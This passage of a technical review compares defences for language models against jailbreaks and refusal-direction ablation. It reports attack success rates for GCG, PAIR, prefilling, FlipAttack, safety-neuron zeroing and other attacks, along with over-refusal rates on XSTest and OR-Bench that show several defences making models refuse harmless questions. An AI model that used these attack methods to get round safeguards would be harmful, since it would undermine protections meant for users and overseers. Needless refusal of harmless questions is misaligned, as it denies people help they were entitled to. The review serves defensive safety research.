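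But the 1% figure measures how the model performs with the same directions removed as in training, while the variant was never trained with those directions removed together. The comparison therefore shows that the training achieved its immediate aim, but not how the model would respond to the removal of directions that were not found during training.

A model could also learn a shortcut, refusing whenever its components along the removed directions are exactly zero, without recognising that the request is harmful. This is possible because the method applies the projection only to harmful requests, so zero components always coincide with a refusal. ReFAT has a similar weakness, while DeepRefusal's loss, as published, also applies the ablation to harmless requests. Fail-closed models also resist jailbreak prompts, which don't set these components to zero, so the shortcut can't fully explain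 their robustness. A simple test would be to ablate the ten directions on harmless prompts and see whether the model still answers, but Coalson and Hong do not report one.

### The directions that barely activate

The first five directions in Llama3-8B have a cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with the model's activations on harmful requests, two to three times as high as on harmless ones. Jailbreak prompts still suppress these directions, but unevenly. GCG weakens all five by 10% to 15%. PAIR and AutoDAN, a method that evolves prompts from existing templates, weaken the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. Coalson and Hong conclude that some directions always remain active enough to enforce refusal. That fits the attacks' low success rates, although each attack weakened all five directions.

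Directions six to ten have a cosine similarity of almost zero with the activations, whatever the prompt. Yet the model still refuses when all ten directions are removed, so something outside their span must be producing the refusals. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds push refusal into nonlinear mechanisms, which no single direction can represent. If they are right, developers could no longer use the usual tools for finding refusal directions to see how the model refuses, or what an attacker might suppress next.

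The search itself may offer a more mundane explanation. In each round it looks for a direction whose ablation stops refusals. If the earlier rounds have succeeded, there may be no such direction, and the search then returns the best of a poor set of candidates. The requirement that each new direction be independent of the earlier ones is also very loose. It admits any unit vector with a residual longer than $10^{-5}$ outside their span, so a vector a thousandth of a degree away from an earlier one would qualify. Coalson and Hong subtract the overlap with earlier directions before measuring activation. If a new direction consists almost entirely of old ones, the remainder may be close to arbitrary and would barely activate.

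If refusal has become nonlinear, the later rounds did something useful that linear tools can't detect, but if the search has run out of candidates, those rounds were mostly additional refusal training. In Gemma2-2B, attack success kept falling until the seventh round, from 54.8% to 1.2%, which is consistent with either explanation. Measuring how much each new direction overlaps with the earlier ones would help distinguish them.

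The pattern in the other models is similar. After training, six of the ten directions in Gemma2-2B and four of the ten in Gemma2-9B reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80% when added individually. Only two in each model reduced it to below 10%. The method seems to produce a few strong refusal directions and several weak ones.

### Directions computed after training

A better test is to compute a new refusal direction on the trained model. Coalson and Hong computed one with the usual difference of averages and another with the gradient-based search, then ablated each separately. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate with the difference-of-averages direction removed, and the second is the rate with the gradient-based direction removed.

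| Training | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.5 / 63.5 | 92.0 / 93.0 | 91.0 / 93.0 | 60.0 / 44.0 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 1.0 / 6.5 | 2.0 / 16.0 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 42.5 / 22.5 |
| CAT | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 25.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 7.0 / 3.0 | 51.5 / 23.5 | 56.5 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.0 / 2.5 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 |
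| Fail-closed alignment | 1.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 17.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Fail-closed alignment has the lowest average, at 2.5%. Its weakest result is on Llama3-8B, where removing one new learned direction succeeded on 17% of requests, while removing all ten directions from training had succeeded on only 1%. The model therefore still had at least one useful direction outside those ten, or one that combined with them in a damaging way. The 17% result is more realistic for the trained model than the 1% result, though it is still much better than 93%.

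CAT's result is also surprising, because it never ablates anything but averaged 5.5%, lower than DeepRefusal's 11.9%. Refusal training with harmful openings also did well on three of the four models. Evidently, a model can become resistant to the removal of one direction without being trained under it, so a low rate in this table is not enough to show that ablation during training was responsible.

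All three studies ablated directions computed from averages in versions of Llama3-8B, but their results are hard to reconcile.

| Training of Llama3-8B | Yu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Coalson and Hong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3% | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| CAT | 36.5% | – | 0.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | 91.0% | 51.5% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | – | 77.7% | 2.0% |
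| DeepRefusal | – | 0.2% | 16.0% |

Some of the differences come from the groups' methods. Yu and colleagues set the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless requests rather than to zero, and their attack was much weaker even on the original model, so ReFAT's 10.4% is not comparable with the figures in the other columns. The groups also used different requests and judges, and some trained their own versions of the defences.

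The latent adversarial training row is harder to explain this way. Yu and colleagues used the model Sheshadri and colleagues released, and the other two groups probably did too. If so, the same weights gave success rates of 45%, 51.5% and 91%. The discrepancies also don't always run in the same direction. Xie and colleagues measured 36.9% for DeepRefusal on Llama2-7B, while Coalson and Hong measured 1.0%.

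The most plausible cause is the choice of direction. Yu and colleagues take a separate direction at each layer from the last token of the request, while the other two groups compute candidates at many layers and token positions and pick one. Removing a direction that has little effect on refusal will make any model look robust. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that refusal no longer depends on a single direction, or that the procedure found a poor one. Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by repeating the extraction with several sets of prompts and reporting the highest success rate. For models said to have redundant refusal directions, they could also extract new directions one after another and remove them together. This would be the natural adaptive attack on fail-closed alignment, which is supposed to preserve refusal even when several directions are removed.

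Coalson and Hong also tried training with averaged directions. On Gemma2-2B, jailbreak success remained low, at 0.9%, but average accuracy on general tests fell by 5.1 points. They suspect that averaged directions overlap with ordinary concepts, so that removing them during training damages unrelated abilities. The gradient-based search tends to avoid such directions, which makes it the better choice here even if the directions it finds are no more effective.

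### Failures that do not involve a direction

Two further tests on the fail-closed models disrupt refusal without removing a direction from the activations. In the first, Coalson and Hong looked for "safety neurons", parts of the network that matter for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones, and set their outputs to zero. They varied how many neurons they zeroed and recorded attack success and general accuracy. In three of the four original models, attack success reached at least 85% with an accuracy loss of under 8%. In the fail-closed models, it first passed 85% at an accuracy loss of about 19%.

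The method had never removed neurons in training, so this is a held-out test, and the result is encouraging. It suggests that refusal had become more entangled with the model's general abilities, which makes it harder to remove without damaging them. The measurement is rough because it counts any reply that doesn't start like a refusal as compliance, even nonsense from a badly damaged model.

The second test was prefilling. Across five models and several lengths of harmful opening, fail-closed training reduced the attack's average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B accounted for nearly all of the remaining successes. On Llama3-8B the rate stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%, even though this was the model that kept refusing with all ten directions ablated. DeepRefusal reports a similar result on the same base model, where the prefilling success rate was 83.7% after training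 on ablation alone and 0.4% once the training included harmful openings. Refusing without the refusal direction appears to be a separate ability from stopping a harmful reply that has already begun, and training Llama3-8B to do the former barely improved the latter.

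## Can training cover directions that nobody has found?

Llama3-8B's remaining vulnerability to prefilling suggests that training mainly protects a model against the kind of failure it was trained on. Chen and colleagues argue that latent training methods share this limit, because each trains against one kind of failure. Targeted latent adversarial training pushes the model towards a harmful reply chosen in advance. ReFAT and DeepRefusal remove the refusal direction, which tends to produce plain compliance. Real jailbreak prompts also elicit harmful answers as role-play, hypothetical scenarios, computer code or text in another language.

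The objection is more convincing for replies than for activations. Targeted training starts a new search for every batch, so a full run exposes the model to thousands of different perturbations, even if they all lead to similar replies.

Better support comes from a different kind of defence. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from largely the same group, tested AlphaSteer, which learns from real jailbreak prompts how to correct a model's activations. The paper reports the average harmfulness of replies on a scale from 0 to 100, as scored by an automated judge called StrongREJECT. On Mistral-7B, AlphaSteer trained on three kinds of jailbreak scored 29.6 on three other kinds. When the training included those kinds too, their average fell to 7.2. Coverage can therefore matter a great deal, at least for a defence that learns from examples. It is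 not yet known whether a search that starts without any jailbreak prompts can provide that coverage.

### Rewarding variety

The target-free method of Chen and colleagues searches for 64 interventions at once. Each is a unit vector $v_k$, which the search multiplies by a fixed strength and adds to every token's activation at layer 10. The search then measures the resulting shift in the activations at layer 20 and averages it over eight harmful prompts to get $c_k$. Shifts that point in different directions on different prompts partly cancel in the average, so $c_k$ is long only if the intervention has a consistent effect across prompts.

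The 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the search maximises its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values:

$$\|C\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i$$

Two shifts of length one show why this rewards variety. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $C^\top C$, whose entries are the dot products between the shifts. For identical and perpendicular shifts, these matrices are

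$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so the identical shifts score $\sqrt{2} + 0 = 1.41$. The second has eigenvalues 1 and 1, so the perpendicular shifts score 2. Adding the lengths would give 2 in both cases.

Longer shifts can still make up for a lack of variety. Two identical shifts of length 1.5 score 2.12, while two perpendicular shifts of length 1 score 2. But the reward for variety grows with the number of shifts. With 64 shifts of length 1, the score is 8 if they are identical and 64 if they are perpendicular.

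The objective contains no term for harm or refusal. It works because the model normally refuses these prompts, so a large and consistent change often means it has stopped refusing. The method then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under the interventions. On harmless requests under the interventions, it penalises departures from the original model's predictions. This prevents the model from refusing whenever its activations look disturbed, as a fail-closed model could.

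In Chen and colleagues' timings, the search finds all 64 interventions in about the time targeted training takes to find one, but it uses far more memory.

### How varied are the simulated failures?

To measure variety in the replies, Chen and colleagues used semantic entropy. For each prompt, they grouped the replies under the different interventions by meaning and calculated

$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

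where $p_m$ is the share of replies in group $m$. The entropy is zero if all the replies mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups. In a ten-step record of one search, the entropy among harmful replies rose from 0.07 to 0.70, while the share of harmful replies rose from 17% to 67%.

An entropy of 0.70 means that a typical prompt produced the equivalent of only about two kinds of harmful reply. For comparison, two equally common groups have an entropy of 0.69 with natural logarithms. However, Chen and colleagues show examples of directions that reliably lead to code, role-play, other languages or direct compliance.

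The shifts themselves ended the search less varied than they started. Chen and colleagues tracked their effective rank, $(\sum_i \sigma_i)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$, which is 1 for the two identical shifts above and 2 for the perpendicular ones. The effective rank started at 55.4 out of a possible 64, fell to 22.1 after one step and ended at 42.3. The random vectors at the start were spread out but mostly too weak to break refusal, and the search reduced that spread in making them stronger.

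The main gap is that Chen and colleagues measured entropy only for their own search. Testing their objection that the older methods produce narrower failures would require measuring entropy for targeted training and ReFAT too.

### Jailbreak scores and over-refusal

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on seven kinds of jailbreak prompt that they had not used in training. The first figure in each cell is the average StrongREJECT score over six of them. The second is the score for CodeChameleon, which presents requests through computer code.

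| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.5 / 23.3 | 14.6 / 22.3 | 55.0 / 25.9 |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | 8.6 / 19.9 | 4.5 / 19.2 | 11.1 / 22.8 |
| ReFAT | 7.2 / 18.9 | 5.2 / 18.7 | 10.4 / 22.3 |
| DeepRefusal | 7.1 / 20.2 | 4.6 / 19.1 | 10.3 / 22.0 |
| Target-free training | 3.7 / 6.3 | 3.5 / 8.3 | 4.7 / 8.9 |

On the six other attacks, the older methods had already removed most of the harm, and target-free training removed some of what remained. On CodeChameleon, the older methods achieved very little, while target-free training cut the score by more than 60% on all three models. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because some of the simulated failures take the form of code. If they are right, this is a good example of variety causing robustness. An easy test would be to remove the directions that lead to code, repeat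 the training and see whether the advantage on CodeChameleon disappears, but they don't report one.

Over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, rose from 5.6% to 12.5% on Qwen, from 10.0% to 19.5% on Llama and from 1.2% to 4.2% on Mistral. The increases on Qwen and Llama were smaller than with any rival defence. But the training data included 1,000 other OR-Bench questions, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether the rival methods trained on them too. If the rival methods did not, the advantage may have come from the data rather than the interventions.

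### Variety or number?

Chen and colleagues came closest to a causal test with an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B that compared training with no perturbation, one targeted direction, 512 directions, and the 64 most dissimilar of those 512. The 64 dissimilar directions protected the model as well as all 512, and both sets did much better than a single direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that protection depends on coverage rather than the number of directions.

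The experiment makes a good case for using many directions, but it doesn't show that their variety is what helps. Showing that would require a run with 64 directions that resemble each other, which the experiment didn't include. In a separate test that varied the number of directions in the search, the gains largely levelled off at 64 without any selection for dissimilarity, so any 64 directions from the search might have matched the full set. Comparing one targeted direction with 64 target-free ones doesn't isolate the effect of variety either, because it changes both the number of directions and the way of finding them.

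### A steering field that runs at inference

The same question arises for *Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026), which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small network that corrects activations while the model runs.

The search resembles the target-free one. It looks for 512 vectors $v$ of length one at an early layer (layer 12 in Llama-3-8B) and pairs them with vectors $u$ at a later layer (layer 20). If $\Delta h(v)$ is the shift that $v$ causes at the later layer, the search maximises

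$$\mathbb{E}\big[u \cdot \Delta h(v)\big] - \lambda\big(\|U^\top U - I\|^2 + \|V^\top V - I\|^2\big)$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the vectors $u$ and $v$. The first term rewards large and consistent shifts, and the second penalises overlap within each set. The nuclear norm later combined these two aims in a single quantity.

The training treats all of the resulting activations as failures to correct, but not all of them are jailbroken. For an average prompt, 148 of the 512 directions produced a clearly harmful reply on Llama-3-8B, and 267 did on Mistral-7B.

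The correction comes from a function $f$ that assigns a single number to any activation. Training makes $f$ higher for activations that lead to refusal than for others, so moving an activation uphill on $f$ should move it towards refusal. When the model is in use, the method takes 20 small uphill steps:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f\big(h^{(k)}\big)$$

It does this at one layer, for one token near the end of the prompt. Two further training terms make $f$ nearly flat around harmless prompts, so that their activations hardly move, and steep around the simulated failures. The search looks for simulated failures where $f$ is still flat, because the current version would fail to correct them.

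The protection lies outside the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out. It therefore suits a company that runs its own chat service but would add nothing to the safety of an open model.

Across six kinds of jailbreak, the average score fell from 14.9 to 4.0 on Llama-3-8B, from 59.7 to 5.3 on Mistral-7B and from 33.3 to 4.5 on Qwen2.5-7B. AlphaSteer scored between 4.5 and 5.9 after training on examples of all six, so matching it without any examples is a respectable result. Over-refusal on OR-Bench rose considerably, from 7.4% to 16.6% on Llama, from 1.7% to 20.7% on Mistral and from 4.6% to 23.3% on Qwen, though it was lower than with the other defences. The training data again included questions from OR-Bench.

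Chen and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on Mistral-7B. Standard GCG scored 63.3 on the original model and 7.1 on the steered one. Optimising the attack text against the steered model raised the score to 12.6, and also searching for activations where $f$ is flat raised it to 15.5. The defence still removed about three quarters of the harm, but roughly twice as much remained as under the non-adaptive attack.

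The two papers report inconsistent results for the same baseline, targeted latent adversarial training. Both give its StrongREJECT scores on the same three models and five of the same attacks, which makes 15 pairs of scores. Four pairs are identical, and eight differ by exactly a whole number, such as 1.40 and 7.40, or 8.27 and 19.27. Reusing old results would explain the identical pairs, but separate measurements would almost never differ by whole numbers so often. The cause may be a copying error, and neither paper explains it. The baseline's over-refusal rates on Mistral-7B also disagree, at 32.3% and 4.7%. Until someone reruns the comparison, the reported margins over this baseline deserve little weight.

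### What "coverage" measures

To explain why the steering works, Chen and colleagues measured how much the simulated activations have in common with real ones. For each kind of jailbreak, they collected real activations and found the ten directions along which these varied most. They then calculated the share of each simulated activation's squared length that lies within those ten directions:

$$\text{coverage}(h) = \frac{\|Ph\|^2}{\|h\|^2}$$

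where $P$ projects onto the ten directions. The coverage they report is the average over the 20 simulated activations that score highest.

During training, coverage rose and harmfulness fell. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of the search that looks for weak spots in $f$, coverage stayed low and the defence was weaker. Replacing the search with one that aims at a fixed opening phrase raised coverage for only some kinds of jailbreak, and the defence was again weaker.

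These two comparisons are useful evidence that the choice of search matters. They are weaker evidence about coverage, partly because the measure shows that some simulated activations lie in the right region, but not how much of that region they fill. Suppose the real activations vary along two directions, and all 20 of the best simulated ones lie along the first. Each has a coverage of 1, so the average is 1, although the simulation has missed the second direction.

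Two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage results are not a formal causal proof, but in their conclusion they call the growth of coverage a "decisive driver" of performance, which goes further than their experiments allow. They could test this claim by training on simulated activations selected for high or low coverage, while keeping the number and strength of the activations the same.

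They also expect that attacks written in ciphers or other artificial encodings may produce activations that are hard to reach by adding a vector. Even a very varied search through such vectors would then miss those activations.

### Varying the prompts instead

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) vary the training prompts. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can take a harmful reply and generate prompts that might have led to that reply. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect. They then trained the model on those prompts with CAT's embedding perturbations.

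The table gives attack success rates on Llama3-8B. Best-of-N makes random changes to a prompt until one version works, and Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
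| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from its results against Inpainting, the same attack that generated its training prompts, although the test requests were new. On the other attacks, DAT did about as well as CAT. The fourth row supports this reading, since training on the generated prompts alone protected well against Inpainting and hardly at all against Best-of-N. The two parts of DeepRefusal showed the same pattern.

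Hu and colleagues introduce the problem by noting that trained models can be defeated by simply putting a request in the past tense or translating it. Their main comparison includes neither trick. In Chen and colleagues' tests, DAT scored between 4 and 10 on translated requests, only slightly better than targeted training. On CodeChameleon it scored between 19 and 21, hardly better than the other older methods.

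Within these limits, DAT offers the best evidence in this group of studies that variety causes robustness. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts per behaviour from one to 16, the success rate of Inpainting fell from 54% to 22%. They gave all the trained models the same number of weight updates, so extra training can't explain the improvement. The rate at which the models answered harmless questions stayed about the same.

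A second experiment suggests that relevance matters at least as much. After training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts, which mostly don't break the model, the model resisted only 39% of Inpainting attacks, compared with 78% after training on the 16 most effective. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, which is still better than training on the 16 least effective.

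Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let $R$ be the average worst-case loss over real language and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If no loss exceeds $M$ in size, then

$$|R - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between the two distributions of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two averages of such losses can never differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, and Hu and colleagues don't estimate it. They also keep only the most effective prompts, so they don't train on the distribution that the theorem describes. The choice seems sensible given the second experiment, but it means that the theorem doesn't explain the results.

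Over-refusal is still a problem. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound unsafe, the score for helpful answers fell from 66% to 46% on Llama3-8B, the same score as with CAT. On Qwen2.5-14B it fell from 75% to 46%, compared with 54% for CAT.

### Sixty-six statements about personality

Latent Personality Alignment tests whether narrow training can give broad protection. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained models on 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people" and "I leave things unfinished". The model learns to answer each statement with "I do not agree with this statement" while an adversary perturbs its activations to make it agree. The training data contains no harmful requests, and the adversary has the same target every time.

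Yet on Qwen3-8B, 30 training steps cut the attack success rate to nearly zero for plain requests and five kinds of jailbreak prompt, with almost no loss on general tests. Two of the five, GCG and AutoPrompt, optimised their text against the trained model. On Llama-3-8B, the method did about as well as targeted latent adversarial training against jailbreaks, but not against plain requests. On Mistral-7B, which had much less safety training, eight steps reduced GCG's success rate from 78% to 3%, but plain requests still succeeded 33% of the time and PAIR 25%.

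Merzouk and colleagues checked whether the model had simply learned to refuse. On 1,000 harmless questions that sound harmful, the original Qwen3-8B refused 53%, the personality-trained model 66%, and a model with targeted latent adversarial training 99%. The 13-point increase from personality training is a drawback, but it is too small to explain the robustness by itself. When they also removed a sentence from the training instructions that allowed the model to decline a question, attack success on plain requests was 4%, so the method doesn't depend on that sentence.

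Merzouk and colleagues' explanation is that undesirable traits and harmful behaviour share some internal structure, so that stabilising one stabilises the other. Their ablations on Qwen3-8B make this doubtful. They tried statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests, randomly shuffled answers, and reversed answers, which taught the model to agree with the undesirable statements. Like the original, all three versions could bring attack success on plain requests below 5%. But the resulting models had less general ability. At that level of robustness, the original version scored at least 19% higher than any other on a short knowledge test. The content of the statements seems to determine how much ability the model keeps, but it is less clear that it determines whether the model resists attack.

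More variety didn't help either. Training on all 3,767 statements in the questionnaire collection, instead of 66, also produced low attack success but damaged general ability much more. Most of the added statements have little to do with safety, so this isn't a clean test of variety. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness requires training on many kinds of failure, at least for the attacks in this study, which didn't include requests presented as code.

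The perturbations seem to matter, because attack success fell as Merzouk and colleagues allowed larger ones, until the gains levelled off. It is still unclear how they protect against harmful requests that the training never mentions. Merzouk and colleagues propose comparing the direction for disagreeing with a statement with the usual refusal direction. If the two nearly coincide, the 66 statements indirectly strengthen the refusal mechanism the model already had.

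## Do the gains hold against jailbreak prompts the training never used, and what do they cost?

The developers' own results are a poor basis for comparing these defences, because each group chose its own requests, judge and version of each attack. Even on the undefended Llama3-8B, GCG's success rate ranged from 17.5% to 39% across five of the studies discussed so far. Coalson and Hong ran the same tests on five defences, using five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. On average, each defence made jailbreak prompts much less successful, but most also made the models refuse many more harmless questions.

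### Five defences against six attacks

The tests used 200 harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak prompt, none of which the defences had trained on. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR optimised their prompts separately against each defended model. The other three attacks did not adapt to the model. HumanJailbreaks puts the request into templates shared online, PAP rephrases it persuasively, and FlipAttack disguises it by rearranging its text.

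The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the five models.

| Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Human templates | PAP | FlipAttack | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.2 | 38.5 | 23.9 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 39.4 | 28.4 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 17.3 | 12.9 | 12.1 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| CAT | 6.0 | 0.1 | 17.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
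| Latent adversarial training | 2.0 | 0.1 | 9.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| DeepRefusal | 6.3 | 1.2 | 10.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Training a model against perturbations to its internal activations also helps it resist jailbreak prompts. Latent adversarial training uses no jailbreak prompts, yet it reduced their average success rate from 28.4% to 2.1%.

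Much of the reduction doesn't require perturbations, though. Refusal training with harmful openings has a high average jailbreak success rate mainly because of one model, Gemma2-9B, where the rate was 39.6%. On the other four models it averaged 4.0%, about the same as CAT.

PAIR was the hardest attack for most of the defences to stop. CAT barely helped against it. On Llama2-7B, the attack's success rate rose from 11.0% to 31.0% after CAT, an increase too large to be due to chance.

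Fail-closed alignment has the lowest average, but its lead over latent adversarial training is only 0.44 percentage points and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.051 after adjustment for multiple comparisons). The order depends on which attacks are included. Excluding PAIR would put latent adversarial training ahead, at 0.6% to 1.5%, while excluding FlipAttack would widen fail-closed alignment's lead, at 1.0% to 2.5%.

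Most of the FlipAttack figure for fail-closed alignment comes from Gemma2-9B, where the attack still succeeded on 21.5% of requests. That is down from 82.0% for the original model, but latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal both reduced it to zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that a more capable model may be better at working out the disguised request. However, the larger Qwen2.5-14B complied with only 3.0% of these requests after the same training, and they think Gemma2-9B may be an outlier.

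Averaging over attacks also makes every defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can use whichever attack works best. If only the most successful of the six attacks on each model is counted, the rate averaged over the models is 6.6% for fail-closed alignment, 9.3% for latent adversarial training, 12.2% for DeepRefusal, 17.7% for CAT and 30.1% for refusal training. The defences rank in the same order as when all six attacks are averaged, but the rates are several times higher.

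The comparison also slightly favours fail-closed alignment. Coalson and Hong chose which version of each fail-closed model to keep by testing on 50 separate requests with every attack except GCG, and they describe no such step for the other defences. GCG is therefore the only attack fully held out for fail-closed alignment, and the two leading methods are almost level on it, at 1.7% and 2.0%.

### Optimised attacks with a fixed goal

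An attack can optimise its text against a defended model without being fully adaptive. GCG optimises its text to make the model start with a standard compliant phrase. A defence can make that phrase very unlikely without making the model much less likely to give the harmful answer in different words.

There is some evidence that this happens. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) measured how likely various models were to begin with such a phrase when answering a harmless request about programming. Models trained with CAT or latent adversarial training gave the phrase an extremely low probability. They think this is because the training data contained similar phrases as examples of harmful replies.

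PAIR depends much less than GCG on a fixed opening, and the results in the table fit this explanation. On the original models, PAIR was about half as successful as GCG. It was about three times as successful as GCG after CAT, and more than four times as successful after latent adversarial training. So the low GCG rates probably overstate how well these two defences protect against other attacks. Repeating GCG with openings chosen to suit each defended model would test this.

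A similar problem arises when a held-out attack shares its objective with the attack used in training. According to Beyer and colleagues, a model trained with R2D2 on GCG's text also resists AutoDAN fairly well but remains vulnerable to PAIR. AutoDAN's text looks very different from GCG's, but both attacks try to make the model begin its response in the same kind of way, so AutoDAN is a weaker test of an R2D2 model's generalisation than it seems. A better test would hold out a whole family of attacks that share an objective.

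### The cost in refused questions

Coalson and Hong measured over-refusal with 50 of the harmless questions in XSTest. The table gives the percentage that each model answered.

| Training | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 94 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 30 | 26 | 40 | 100 | 98 |
| CAT | 20 | 18 | 64 | 72 | 58 |
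| Latent adversarial training | 10 | 60 | 76 | 74 | 86 |
| DeepRefusal | 60 | 70 | 34 | 62 | 72 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 46 | 92 | 88 | 76 | 96 |

The same method can reduce helpfulness much more in one model than in another. Latent adversarial training reduced the number of questions Llama2-7B answered from 36 to 5, but reduced the number Qwen2.5-14B answered only from 47 to 43. Part of the reason may be that Sheshadri and colleagues used a less effective term to preserve helpfulness in Llama-2. Llama2-7B was also unusually quick to refuse before this training, so a small increase in refusals may have been enough to make it refuse almost everything that sounded dangerous.

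Compliance with ordinary requests fell much less. On 1,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, every defended model answered at least 85%, and most answered more than 95%. Coalson and Hong's headline compliance rate of 88.5% for fail-closed alignment is the average of its Alpaca and XSTest results. On XSTest alone, fail-closed alignment averages 80%, down from 92% for the original models, and the other four defences average between 46% and 61%.

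Fail-closed alignment has an advantage here as well. Its training data included 200 other XSTest questions, paired with helpful answers, to discourage the model from refusing harmless prompts that contain alarming words. This is sensible, but it means that the 50 test questions closely resemble ones the model was trained on. The models for the other defences came from their developers or were trained with the developers' code, so they may not have been trained on similar questions.

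How a method updates the weights also affects the results. Coalson and Hong retrained Gemma2-9B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The model's resistance to the four attacks they tested hardly changed, but its headline compliance rate rose from 86.1% to 94.4%, so its XSTest compliance must have risen from 76% to at least 88%. The increase is as large as many of the differences between methods in the table.

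### The cost in ordinary ability

Most of the defences barely lowered scores on multiple-choice tests of reading, reasoning and general knowledge. Average accuracy was 63.4% for the original models and between 62.1% and 62.9% with four of the five defences. With the fifth, refusal training with harmful openings, it was 55.4%.

The effect is larger in longer conversations. Coalson and Hong used MT-Bench, in which another language model grades replies in multi-turn conversations from 0 to 10. The original models averaged 6.6. Fail-closed alignment reduced this to 6.3, latent adversarial training to 5.9, DeepRefusal to 5.8, CAT to 5.6 and refusal training to 4.9. These defences evidently damage the ability to write a good reply more than the ability to choose the right answer from a list, so a study that reports only multiple-choice accuracy can miss a noticeable loss of quality.

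A further test on Granite-4.1-8B, a model from 2026, shows why attack success and over-refusal have to be reported together. DeepRefusal reduced the average success rate of the six attacks from 46.0% to 0.7%, while fail-closed alignment reduced it to 1.9%. But the DeepRefusal model answered only 38% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 94% before training, and the fail-closed model answered all of them.

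### Circuit breakers

The risk of testing on familiar questions is easier to see with circuit breakers, a defence that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The method changes the internal representations that lead to harmful text instead of teaching the model to refuse. If the model starts to comply, it is meant to produce nonsense. Early results were very strong, including against attacks that could change the prompt's embeddings without limit.

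Later tests have revised those results. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reached a 100% success rate with a stronger embedding attack. They caution that this may not transfer to attacks ordinary users can carry out.

Hu and colleagues tested attacks that use only text. On Llama3-8B with circuit breakers, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests and PAIR on 9%, but Best-of-N, which tries random variations of a prompt, succeeded on 56%, and prompts generated by a diffusion model succeeded on 92%. At least one of the study's five attacks worked on 94% of requests.

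Latent adversarial training had the same overall rate of 94%, but with a different pattern. It stopped Best-of-N completely but failed against 94% of the diffusion-model attacks. Coalson and Hong measured an average of 2.0% for latent adversarial training on the same base model, but their six attacks include nothing like the diffusion-model prompts, so their average couldn't reveal this weakness. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness to requests presented as computer code.

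The measured effect of circuit breakers on over-refusal also depends on the test. On XSTest, Hu and colleagues report that Llama3-8B scored 67% with circuit breakers and 66% without them, which would mean that the defence did not increase over-refusal. But they warn that the circuit-breaker training data included XSTest, so the score is weak evidence of how the model handles other questions. On OR-Bench, Chen and colleagues found that circuit breakers raised over-refusal from 7.4% to 49.0% on the same base model and from 1.7% to 83.3% on Mistral-7B.

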